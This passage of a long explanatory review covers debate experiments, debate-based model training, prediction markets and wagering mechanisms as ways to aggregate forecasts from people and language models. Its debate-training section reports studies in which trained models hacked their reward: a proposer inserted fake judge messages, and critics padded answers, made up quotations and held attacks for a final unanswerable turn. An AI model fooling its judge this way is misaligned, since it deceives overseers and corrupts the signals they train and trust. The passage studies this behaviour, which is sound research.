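People who heard a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement with debate was real, but the evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than it seems. The percentages imply only about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the final nine-point difference could easily be chance. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

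The title is also a little too strong about AI judges, since GPT-5.2 did improve. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The models had probably seen most of these facts in training, while the people hadn't. This explanation fits the 2024 results with hidden texts, but it doesn't account for why some models got worse.

Carro and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the gap in ability between judge and debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found in 2024 that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Gemma is far weaker than Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to it in ability. But the gap is presumably largest for people on these topics, and they improved, so ability alone can't explain the results.

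They also combined several judges. When people's votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their verdicts, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges gave up right answers 18.7% of the time and corrected wrong ones 25.8% of the time, so discussion favoured the right answer. The mixed panels also had varied personas, and the prompts had told every judge what to believe at the start, so the mix of models may not fully explain the difference.

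### Debate used to train a model

In all these experiments, the models were already trained and received no reward for winning a debate. They were prompted to argue well, and they did. To test the incentive that Irving and colleagues had in mind, researchers have to train the debaters with the judge's verdicts as rewards and see what they learn.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was an early attempt to train models to debate. Judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained against each other. The debaters argued for assigned answers, so the study doesn't show whether training makes a model's own answers more truthful.

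In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems. A weaker, frozen Gemini model judged each solution eight times. The proposer's reward was the share of verdicts that favoured its solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used an answer key only to measure progress.

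Without a critic, the proposer learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, it was inserting fake messages from the judge or a critic into almost every solution. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed close to its peak. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%. Avoiding the later decline matters more than the two extra points, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

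The critic learned to fool the judge too. In early trials, it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. Even then, telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because its reward depended on the judge rejecting them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Letting the proposer reply kept the weaker judge more reliable and improved the proposer's accuracy.

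*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes similar behaviour in a few training runs that all used the same random seed (the number that determines a run's random choices). In the longer debates, the critic learned to call a solution correct at first and then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the proposer's accuracy kept rising. This is possible because a proposer can still learn from a harsh judge as long as right answers do better than wrong ones.

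The zero-sum reward gives a critic a reason to look for mistakes, but the critic earns the same reward for a false objection that the judge believes. The proposer can answer such an objection only if the rules give it another turn and the judge can follow the reply. Both training experiments used mathematics problems with known answers, where a judge can check much of an argument for itself. A judge may find false objections harder to recognise on questions of value or policy.

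In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator and report that the method consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. They used very small models, with about a billion parameters each. They also trained the estimator to minimise its Brier score instead of giving it the zero-sum reward the theorem assumes, so their result is weak evidence about whether the theorem's incentives would work.

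## Prediction markets, with human and machine traders

Prediction markets pay traders according to what happens, whereas in a debate a good speaker can fool the judge. A contract pays $1 if a given event happens, so someone who thinks it has a 70% chance expects to profit by buying at 50 cents or selling at 90. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, until nobody wants to trade further.

Many markets match buyers with sellers, as a stock exchange does. This works poorly when few people are interested, because a person with good evidence may find nobody to trade with. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) also describes a paradox. In such a market, one trader's gain is another's loss, so a rational trader should suspect that anyone willing to take the other side of a bet may know something they don't. If everyone reasons this way, nobody trades and the price carries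 no information.

### A market maker that always quotes a price

The economist Robin Hanson proposed replacing the missing trading partner with a program. His *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) describes an automated market maker that accepts any trade at a price set by a formula. The operator covers the market maker's losses, so traders as a group can profit, which removes the paradox.

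The most widely used version has a cost function. Let *q*₁ be the number of "yes" shares that traders hold and *q*₂ the number of "no" shares. The total that traders have paid in is, up to a constant,

$$C(q_1,q_2)=b\,\ln\!\left(e^{q_1/b}+e^{q_2/b}\right)$$

A trader who buys shares pays the resulting increase in *C*. The price of the next small piece of a "yes" share is the slope of *C*:

$$p=\frac{e^{q_1/b}}{e^{q_1/b}+e^{q_2/b}}$$

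The operator chooses *b*, which sets how many shares it takes to move the price.

Suppose *b* is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 0.50. A trader who wants to raise it to 0.70 must buy 84.7 "yes" shares, which cost $51.1. If the event happens, the shares pay $84.7 and the trader makes $33.6. If it doesn't, the trader loses the whole $51.1. These amounts are exactly *b* times the change in the log score that the trader brought about:

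$$100\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5}=33.6\qquad\qquad 100\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5}=-51.1$$

The market maker therefore acts as a scoring rule. Hanson (2007) explains in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that anyone may replace the current probability with a new one if they agree to pay the previous reporter according to the old report. They are then paid according to the new report. Because the log score is proper, a trader who trades once does best by moving the price to their true belief. For a trader who believes the probability is 70%, the possible stopping prices compare as follows.

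| New price | Profit if yes | Profit if no | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | $18.2 | −$22.3 | $6.1 |
| 0.70 | $33.6 | −$51.1 | **$8.2** |
| 0.80 | $47.0 | −$91.6 | $5.4 |

If a second trader then moves the price from 0.70 to 0.90 and the event happens, that trader makes $25.1. The operator has lost $58.8 in all, the same as if one person had moved the price from 0.50 to 0.90. The cost depends only on the first and last prices, however many people trade in between. With *m* possible outcomes and equal starting prices, the operator can never lose more than

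$$b\ln m$$

which is $69.3 here. This happens when traders push the price of the right answer all the way to $1.

Chen and Pennock call the choice of *b* more art than science. With *b* at 100, a trader with only $20 can raise the price from 0.50 to no more than 0.59, however good the evidence. With *b* at 10, the same $20 would raise it to 0.93, and the operator would risk only about $6.90. But a careless trader with $20 could move the price just as far in the wrong direction.

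The rule is also incentive compatible only for people who trade once, because those who trade again can profit by first misleading others. Suppose a trader whose evidence supports a probability of 70% pushes the price down from 0.50 to 0.40. Others take this for bad news and push it to 0.20, and the trader then buys it back up to 0.70. The trader's expected profit is about $48, compared with $8.2 for honest trading. The bluff works only if the others fall for it.

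### Wealth as a weight

In a market without a market maker, the price depends on how much each trader is willing to bet. A common answer comes from the Kelly rule, under which a bettor chooses the stake that makes the bettor's wealth grow fastest over many bets. If the price is *p*ₘ and a trader believes the probability is a higher number *p*, the rule says to spend this fraction of the trader's wealth on "yes":

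$$\frac{p-p_m}{1-p_m}$$

A trader whose belief *p* is below the market price *p*ₘ spends the fraction (*p*ₘ − *p*)/*p*ₘ of their wealth on "no". Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, showed that when everyone bets this way, supply and demand balance when the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. In this example, three traders hold $100 between them.

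| Trader | Wealth | Belief | Bet | Wealth after yes | Wealth after no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 | 0.9 | $33.9 on yes | $65.2 | $16.1 |
| B | $30 | 0.6 | $3.9 on no | $26.1 | $38.7 |
| C | $20 | 0.3 | $11.3 on no | $8.7 | $45.2 |

The price is

$$0.5\times0.9+0.3\times0.6+0.2\times0.3=0.69$$

After a "yes", each trader's wealth is multiplied by their belief divided by the price, so A ends up with 50 × 0.9/0.69, or $65.2. If we treat each trader's share of the wealth before the event as the probability that their forecasts are the right ones to follow, the shares afterwards are exactly the probabilities given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. If the same three people hold the same beliefs about a similar question next week, the price will be 0.77, because A now has more money.

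So a market of Kelly bettors learns whom to trust without anyone calculating weights. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that its total log score over any series of questions is at most

$$\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

worse than that of any single trader, where *w* is that trader's initial share of the wealth. For a trader who starts with 1% of the money, the limit is 4.6 points. Over 1,000 questions, this comes to less than 0.005 points per question, even if an opponent chose the outcomes to make the market look bad.

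The proof assumes that traders don't learn from the price. As with the averages of human forecasts discussed earlier, the price therefore can't go above the highest belief among the traders, even when their separate pieces of evidence together support a higher probability. The model uses Bayes' rule to choose among the traders' beliefs, but doesn't pool their evidence.

When a market weights traders by wealth, splitting $50 among ten copies of a model gives no more influence on the price than giving all $50 to one copy, whereas ten copies in a majority vote get ten votes. Copies do add influence if the market's operator gives each new account its own starting balance.

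Many real bettors stake only part of what the Kelly rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that betting half the recommended amount is the same as betting the full amount on a belief halfway between one's own and the market price. Betting half also halves a trader's weight. If A did this in the example, the price would drop from 0.69 to 0.62. Cautious traders therefore have less influence, even when their caution is unrelated to the quality of their evidence.

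### Reading other traders' evidence from the price

A price can move beyond everyone's initial belief if traders work out what earlier trades mean. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can do this in 4,076 markets with three traders each. The traders used Hanson's market maker, and each had private information about three yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false.

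In the easiest version, each trader knew one fact, all three facts were true, and the contract paid if at least two were. A trader who knows only that one fact is true should put the chance of payment at 75%, so the first trader moves the price to 0.75. The second trader can infer from that price that the first trader's fact is true as well as their own, which means the contract is certain to pay. An average of the three traders' private beliefs would have been 75%.

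In the hardest version, each trader knew the other two traders' facts but not their own, and the contract paid only if exactly two of the three facts were true. All three were true, so the contract was worth nothing. The first two traders should leave the price at 0.50. The third has to infer from the unchanged price that their own fact is true, because the second trader would have moved the price if it were false. The third should then sell.

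In the median market, the models gave the right outcome a probability of nearly 100% in the two easier versions, 73% in the next and 50% in the hardest, which is no better than chance. Galanis notes that people in similar experiments also struggle to reason about each other beyond about two steps. Public comments, more rounds of trading and instructions to think ahead each made no significant difference.

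Most of these markets used models available in January 2026. In April, Galanis ran 576 more with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions but still failed in the hardest, where their prices tended to stay near 0.50. The weaker models had more often been confidently wrong. Later models may do better, and real traders seldom face puzzles this pure. But the experiment shows that putting private evidence into a market isn't enough, because the traders also have to interpret each other's trades.

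Human traders also leave evidence out of prices. Page and Siemroth analysed 664 laboratory markets and found that prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information, according to Galanis's literature review. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2019), Dana, Atanasov and colleagues asked traders directly for their probabilities. Combining these reports with the market price gave significantly better forecasts than the price alone, so the traders had information that the price did not reflect.

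### What the price depends on

A market can aggregate little unless some traders have private evidence and can afford to trade on it. According to Galanis's review, Bossaerts and colleagues found that informed traders were a small minority in real markets that used Hanson's rule, and that markets with informed traders forecast better than those without. The number of traders is therefore a weak guide to the quality of the price.

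Traders also have to trust the resolution, since they are betting on what the operator will declare. Suppose everyone knows that an event has happened but believes there is a 10% chance that the operator will wrongly rule that it hasn't. The contract should then trade at about 90 cents, and an observer who doesn't know this will mistake doubt about the operator for doubt about the event. Chen and Pennock point out that people must be able to establish the outcome clearly afterwards. This excludes many questions about quality or taste.

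### Herding and manipulation

Anyone can see the current price before trading. If traders believe others know more than they do, they may accept that price, and a mistaken price then looks like a consensus.

Hanson's market maker pays nothing to a trader who copies the price, because copying leaves the log score unchanged, whereas a discussion can reward people for conforming. But copying costs nothing either, and small errors may not be worth correcting. With *b* at 100, a trader who believes the probability is 0.55 when the price is 0.60 can expect to make only about 50 cents by correcting it, while risking $8.70.

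This may help explain the result of a field experiment in Galanis's review. Researchers randomly pushed the prices of 817 prediction markets up or down, and the effect was still visible after 60 days. It would have disappeared if informed traders had quickly corrected every one of these changes.

Someone might also manipulate the price, for instance to make a candidate look stronger. Hanson replies that manipulators' losses reward the traders who correct the price. Suppose the evidence supports 30% and a manipulator raises the price from 0.30 to 0.60. The manipulator should then expect to lose $18.4, and whoever moves the price back should expect to gain the same amount. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, argues that wealthy manipulators would even be good for markets on climate change, because their money would attract better-informed traders.

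Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, give a mathematical model of a market in which a manipulator wants the price to be close to some target, and the other traders are unsure what that target is. The average target has no effect on prices, because the other traders expect it and trade against it. More uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate, because it raises the profit from being informed.

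In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues ran a laboratory market in which outsiders with no information of their own used prices to forecast an asset's value. When the researchers gave some traders a reason to mislead the outsiders, those traders tried to move prices, but the outsiders' forecasts did not become measurably less accurate.

The reply depends on other traders having the evidence, money and attention to respond. The manipulators in the laboratory faced informed opponents in a small market. In the field experiment, informed traders apparently did not oppose many of the artificial price changes. A well-funded market on a prominent election fits Hanson's assumptions better than a market on an obscure question with few traders.

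### Real money and play money

Money in a prediction market gives people a reason to look for evidence and determines how much each person can move the price. Play money can determine each trader's influence without giving them a reason to look for evidence. If everyone starts with the same balance, a trader can become rich only by winning bets, so wealth reflects a forecasting record. With real money, wealth may also reflect an inheritance or a well-paid job.

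Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, cite earlier work showing that markets can function well without real money. Hanson (2007) mentions play-money markets that successfully forecast film revenues and scientific progress. Real money might still make the same traders more accurate, but that probably depends on what else motivates them.

In the Good Judgment Project's markets, each trader started with $10,000 in play money, and a leader board listed the 50 richest. As elsewhere in the project, rewards depended on rank, which can encourage gambling. One large bet can also account for much of a trader's balance. This fits the finding by Atanasov and colleagues that traders' earnings rankings were less stable from year to year than Brier-score rankings in the project's forecasting polls.

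Real money attracts professional effort, and some of that effort now goes into AI traders. Astral Codex Ten reports one founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Such stories can't show how well AI traders do in general, because people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. But if AI traders keep winning, real-money prices will increasingly reflect their judgements.

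### Markets against scored crowds

Early evidence for markets often came from comparisons with opinion polls. Hanson cites figures in which the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people bet small sums on US elections, were closer to the result than major polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. But opinion polls measure how people would vote, not who they think will win, so a fairer comparison is with a crowd of forecasters who state probabilities and are scored on them.

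In the Good Judgment Project's early results, the market beat plain averages but lost to adjusted team forecasts. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports the same ranking over two years, 261 events and more than 2,400 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to trade in a market that matched buyers with sellers, or to state probabilities individually or in teams.

The adjustments gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. A market already does some of this, because the latest trades set the price and successful traders have more money. This could explain why the market beat a simple mean but lost its lead when the researchers built similar features into the average. Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets* describes the winning teams as groups of up to 15 people working together, an advantage the market lacked.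 The experiment therefore compared two complete systems and didn't isolate the effect of trading itself.

Atanasov and colleagues later repeated the comparison using Hanson's market maker. In a randomised test on 147 questions, the market maker had been more accurate than the buyer-and-seller market, especially when there were few traders. The new comparison also included superforecasters, whom the earlier one had left out. The table gives Brier scores for 136 questions on the original scale from 0 to 2.

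| Crowd | Market | Weighted team forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters | 0.173 | 0.156 |

The difference between the two systems could easily be due to chance. Choosing better forecasters made a much clearer difference, lowering the Brier score by about a fifth in both systems, even though the ordinary crowds were more than three times as large. The superforecasters were not randomly assigned to the two systems, and many chose their own, so the comparison within the bottom row is weaker than the one in the row above.

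The day before the US midterm elections of November 2026, superforecasters' forecasts for 16 Senate races could be compared with prices on Polymarket, a large real-money prediction market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, on the modern scale. These figures assume that Mary Peltola won Alaska, where the race was still too close to call when Good Judgment published them. If she lost, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.

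Good Judgment scored its own product here, and 16 races is a very small sample. The results are also related, because a national swing towards one party affects every race. Superforecasters gave the Democrats higher chances than Polymarket did in Iowa (52% against 43%), Ohio (85% against 74%) and Michigan (84% against 75%), and Democrats won all three. Those races account for nearly three quarters of the superforecasters' lead. If Iowa alone had gone the other way, the lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004.

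Statistical models based on polls did about as well as the markets. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists the final probabilities of a Democratic majority in the House of Representatives. Morris's own model gave 98%, Polymarket 94.5% and Kalshi 94%, while other forecasters ranged from 84% to 96%. A single result can't show which of such close forecasts is more accurate. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that the markets were no better than election forecasts for most of the race but did better near election day, when polls had become stale.

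This timing fits the earlier experiments, in which team forecasts beat the market by the most at the start of long questions. Prices may be least accurate when the outcome is far away and few people have a reason to trade, and most accurate when news arrives that traders can act on at once.

### A market of language models

The people in these markets had read different news and had different experiences. Copies of one language model can add much less to each other's judgements. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) built markets from such copies to measure how much a group would gain.

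The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each offered the correct answer and one wrong answer. Ten traders started with $100 each and traded through Hanson's market maker, with *b* set to 100. They took turns in random order for three rounds per question and carried their winnings and losses across the 50 questions.

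The correlation between two honest traders' errors was 0.70, which makes ten traders worth about 1.4 independent ones by the effective-number formula. The market was right on 67.6% of questions, while a single copy of the model answering alone was right on 70.2%. The paper gives the same 67.6% for a market with one dishonest trader, and its appendix gives 68.0% for ten honest ones, which is still below the single copy's score. Adding traders didn't help.

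| Traders | Market accuracy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.6% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 1.48 |

All of these accuracies are within the margin of error of the lone copy's, as one would expect when no trader has private evidence.

### Preference training and correlated errors

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers train a model on pairs of answers to favour the one that people or another model preferred. They compared versions of the same models saved before and after this step.

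| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, Princeton versions | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The increase in all three rows is good evidence that preference training makes copies of a model more likely to err together. The last row probably overstates the effect, because that model was barely better than a coin toss before the training, and copies that guess at random make unrelated errors.

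Accuracy rose in every case despite the higher correlation. The correlation probably rose because preference training makes a model give the same answer more consistently. Lowering the randomness of a model's word choices has a similar effect. When Begin and colleagues reduced Llama's randomness setting from 1.0 to 0.3, the correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.85 while accuracy hardly changed. Preference training may therefore reduce what a second copy can add without making the first copy less reliable.

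The before-and-after tests also compare each model only with itself, so they don't show that preference training makes models from different developers err alike, which would be a greater problem for a market open to everyone. The correlation averaged 0.40 between four model families and 0.68 between copies of the same model. Ten traders with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent traders.

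Giving the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with roles and 70.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Giving the copies different levels of randomness lowered the correlation about as much, but accuracy dropped to 66.0%.

### Trading compared with discussion

Begin and colleagues also had the agents discuss the questions instead of trading. They made some of the agents dishonest, telling them to work out the right answer and then bet or argue against it. The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

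| Honest and dishonest agents | Market | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 67.6% ± 5.2 | 74.0% ± 2.3 |
| 5 and 5 | 59.2% ± 6.7 | 67.3% ± 4.7 |
| 2 and 8 | 58.8% ± 2.7 | 50.0% ± 11.3 |
| 1 and 9 | 59.6% ± 5.7 | 44.0% ± 4.5 |

Discussion did better with an honest majority and the market did better with a dishonest one, though the intervals are clearly separate only in the last row. Begin and colleagues suggest that misleading arguments spread faster than other agents can correct them. The market also had the advantage that traders kept their winnings, so a trader who bet against the truth tended to lose money and have less influence on later questions. The discussions kept no record of who had been right. A better test of whether trading itself helps would compare the market with a discussion followed by a vote weighted by each agent's record.

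In a further experiment, dishonest traders skipped a bet when the true answer's price was already above 0.65. With two honest traders and eight dishonest ones, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2%. Begin and colleagues take this to suggest that the cost of overturning a confident price deters attackers.

But 77.2% is higher than the ten honest traders achieved, which suggests a different explanation. A dishonest trader that is mistaken about the truth bets on the right answer by accident, and the skipping rule kept these bets while removing many of the harmful ones. The rule also used the price of the true answer, which a real attacker might not know. And it made the attackers skip expensive trades, whereas someone who wants to mislead the public may be willing to lose money on them.

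The study has other limits, most of which Begin and colleagues acknowledge. The market experiments used small models and two-option questions about settled facts, so they don't show how well stronger models would trade on future events after searching for news. Questions about popular misconceptions are also likely to produce shared errors. A single copy of the model scored 70.2% here but 76.4% on the same kind of question elsewhere in the paper, which suggests how much results vary with 50 questions at a time.

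The traders also followed a fixed betting formula. Each one spent a share of its wealth equal to its stated confidence minus the price. Stated confidence was usually between 90% and 100%, whether or not the answer was right. A trader who was 95% confident would spend $45 of its starting $100 and move the price from 0.50 to 0.68 in one trade. Traders with better-calibrated confidence would bet less on doubtful answers, which could improve the price even if the number of wrong answers stayed the same.

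## Wagers as weights on model answers

In a prediction market, the size of a trader's bet depends on both the trader's belief and the current price. In a wagering mechanism, each participant submits a probability and a separate stake, once and without seeing the others' submissions. When the question resolves, the organiser divides the staked money according to how well each forecast scored. The organiser can also use the stakes as weights in an average of the forecasts, which works well if participants stake most when they know most.

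### Dividing the pot by score

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, proposed the rule on which later work builds. Let *m* be a participant's stake and *s* its score, here 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Participant *i* makes a profit of

$$m_i\left(s_i-\frac{\sum_j m_j s_j}{\sum_j m_j}\right)$$

So a participant gains by scoring above the stake-weighted average and loses by scoring below it. In this example, the three traders from the Kelly market each stake all their money.

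| Participant | Stake | Forecast | Profit after yes | Profit after no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 | 0.9 | $7.05 | −$13.95 |
| B | $30 | 0.6 | −$0.27 | $5.13 |
| C | $20 | 0.3 | −$6.78 | $8.82 |

The stake-weighted forecast is 0.69, the same as the price in the Kelly market, where wealth set the weights. The profits add up to zero either way, so the organiser doesn't have to contribute any money. Less money changes hands than in the market, where A made $15.2 after a "yes".

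A's own score is also part of the average that A has to beat. If *M* is the total staked, A's report affects A's expected profit only through

$$m_A\left(1-\frac{m_A}{M}\right)\times\text{A's expected score}$$

The multiplier is positive and doesn't depend on the report, so A does best by maximising the expected score, which means reporting honestly. If A believes 90%, A's expected profit is $4.95 from reporting 90% and $4.70 from reporting 100%.

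The rule is also sybilproof, meaning that participants gain nothing by using false identities. If A divides the $50 between two accounts with the same forecast, nobody's total payout changes. Lambert and colleagues prove that, among rules with smooth payouts, this family is the only one that is sybilproof, balances the budget, rewards honesty, treats participants alike and never lets one participant profit from another's improvement.

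### The best stake is all or nothing

Suppose a participant expects to outscore the others by *a*, and the others have staked *R* in total. Its expected profit from a stake of *m* is then

$$a\,\frac{mR}{m+R}$$

which keeps rising with *m* whenever *a* is positive. By A's own beliefs, A's advantage is 0.198 and the others have staked $50. A therefore expects $4.95 from a stake of $50, $6.60 from $100 and $9.43 from $1,000. With an advantage of only 0.001, A would still do best to stake as much as possible, and with a negative advantage A would do best to stake nothing.

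A stake shows whether a participant expects to beat the others, but not by how much. This was a minor issue for Lambert and colleagues, because they assumed that people choose their stakes in advance from a fixed budget. It matters more when the stakes are used as weights.

Under a proper scoring rule, a participant who fully trusts its own forecast expects that forecast to score at least as well as any other fixed forecast. If all participants were this confident, they would stake their whole budgets, and the weights would equal the budgets. A participant has a reason to stake less only if it suspects that the others know something it doesn't.

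### When the others' stakes carry information

That suspicion causes a problem for the honesty proof, which treats the multiplier (1 − *m*/*M*) as unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a participant stakes $1 and believes the event has a 50% chance. It also expects well-informed participants to stake $9 in total if the event is going to happen and $1 if it isn't. Its multiplier is then 0.9 after a "yes" and 0.5 after a "no", so its score counts for more after a "yes". The most profitable report is

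$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.5}\approx 64\%$$

although the participant believes 50%.

*An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) therefore limits the honesty result to people with "immutable" beliefs, who would not change their minds if they saw others' bets. It also shows that the bias disappears as each participant's share of the money shrinks. If the others in the example stake a hundred times as much, the best report is 50.2%. But a panel of four or five models is small enough for the bias to matter.

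### A charge that grows with the stake

In July 2026, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, changed the payout to address both problems. They call their family of rules WALLA. A participant with stake *w* and score *s* receives

$$w\,(s-b-c\,w)$$

where *b* is a baseline computed only from the other participants' forecasts and stakes, and *c* is a constant that the organiser chooses. The last term is a charge of *cw*², so doubling the stake quadruples the charge.

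If the participant's expected advantage over the baseline is *a*, its expected payout is *aw* − *cw*². The slope of this expression is *a* − 2*cw*, which is zero at

$$w^*=\frac{a}{2c}$$

If the advantage is 0.10 and *c* is 0.25, the best stake is 0.10/0.50 = 0.2, and the expected payout is 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. A stake of 0.1 or 0.3 would lower the expected payout to 0.0075, and a stake of 0.4 would lower it to zero. A participant with half the advantage should stake half as much, and one that expects to lose should stake nothing.

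The proof that honest reporting is best is now shorter. The participant's own forecast affects only *s*, because *b* comes from the others and *cw* depends only on the stake. At any positive stake, the participant therefore does best by maximising its expected score, which under a proper score means reporting honestly. This holds even if the others' stakes carry information about the outcome, because the baseline is subtracted from the score and no longer multiplies it. The participant in the last example would report 50%. The proof assumes that participants care only about their expected payout on each question.

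The best stake depends on the advantage a participant believes it has, and this can produce poor weights. Suppose A, B and C each fully trust their own forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and know the others' forecasts. With the baseline set to the others' average score and *c* at 0.25, their stakes settle at about 0.59, 0.18 and 0.59. The two extreme forecasters get the most weight only because they disagree most with the others. The stakes become useful only if participants learn from results when the others know better.

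### Two baselines and a subsidy

Luo and colleagues offer two versions of the baseline. WALLA I uses the stake-weighted average of the other participants' scores. WALLA II averages their forecasts and then scores the average.

WALLA I lets a participant lock in a profit when the others disagree. Suppose two rivals with equal stakes forecast 90% and 30%. Their average score is 0.75 if the event happens and 0.55 if it doesn't. Someone who reports 60% scores 0.84 or 0.64, 0.09 better in both cases. The 0.09 is the rivals' diversity, as in the earlier formula for averages. With *c* at 0.25, a stake of 0.18 guarantees a profit of 0.0081 to someone who knows nothing about the event but can guess the rivals' forecasts. The original rule has the same loophole. Yiling Chen, Devanur, Pennock and Vaughan pointed it out in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (2014), noting that rewards then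 don't necessarily go to the best-informed participants.

WALLA II removes the loophole because copying the rivals' average forecast only ties with the baseline. But it can reward one participant for another's improvement. Suppose you believe 50%, one rival says 100% with a stake of 1, and another says 0% with a stake of 2. Their stake-weighted average is 33%. If the first rival moves to your 50%, the average drops to 17%. Your expected advantage rises from 0.028 to 0.111 because the first rival's error no longer partly offsets the second's. An organiser must therefore choose between a rule that outsiders can exploit and one under which a competitor's better forecast may raise your pay.

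Neither version balances the budget, but the organiser's loss on any question is at most

$$\frac{(\text{highest possible score}-\text{lowest})^2}{4c}$$

however many participants there are. With scores from 0 to 1 and *c* at 0.25, the limit is 1. The organiser pays this much when a perfect forecaster stakes 2 against rivals who are certain, wrong and have staked almost nothing. Doubling *c* halves the limit and also halves everyone's best stake. The weights depend only on the ratios between stakes, so the combined forecast would be the same, but participants would have less to gain from being right.

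*A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) instead keeps total payouts from the stakes equal to the total staked and lets a client add outside money, which participants share in proportion to their stake multiplied by a score.

### Teaching a model what to stake

To try the rule on language models, Luo and colleagues left each model's weights unchanged and attached a small neural network that set the model's stake. The network took as input the model's internal state after it had processed the question and any accompanying document. Each model's forecast came directly from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers.

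After each question, the network could work out what it should have staked. With *c* at 0.25, a stake of 0.2 and a payout of 0.03 imply a realised advantage of

$$\frac{0.03}{0.2}+0.25\times0.2=0.20$$

so the best stake in hindsight was 0.4. If the realised advantage was negative, the best stake was zero. The researchers trained each network to predict this hindsight stake. No participant had to reveal its internal state to the others or to the organiser, whereas centrally learned weights require access to every model.

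This training method doesn't quite produce the stake given by the theorem. Suppose a model beats the others by 0.4 on 30% of similar questions and trails by 0.4 on the rest. Its expected advantage is −0.16, so it should stake nothing. But the hindsight stakes are 0.8 on 30% of the questions and zero on the others, and a network trained to predict them will output a stake near their average, 0.24. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method pushes stakes less strongly towards zero, and say that this encourages continued participation.

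On medical exam questions, two of the four models lost money on average, although they could have staked nothing. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, all four lost money on average, though two of the losses could be due to chance.

### How well the weights worked

The experiments used four small open models: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and two medical models, Aloe and BioMistral. The strongest comparison method was a centrally trained network that took every model's internal state as input and learned the weights directly. In the first two rows of the table, one randomly chosen participant received a biomedical question from the PubMedQA test and the research abstract needed to answer it, while the others received only the question.

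| Test | Plain average | Best single participant | WALLA I | Central network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, four copies of Aloe | 71.7% | 87.6% (with the abstract) | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| PubMedQA, four different models | 76.5% | not reported | 82.1% | 84.8% |
| Medical exams (MedMCQA) | 76.5% | 79.8% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| MMLU | 85.2% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 87.4% | 90.4% | 89.9% | 90.4% |

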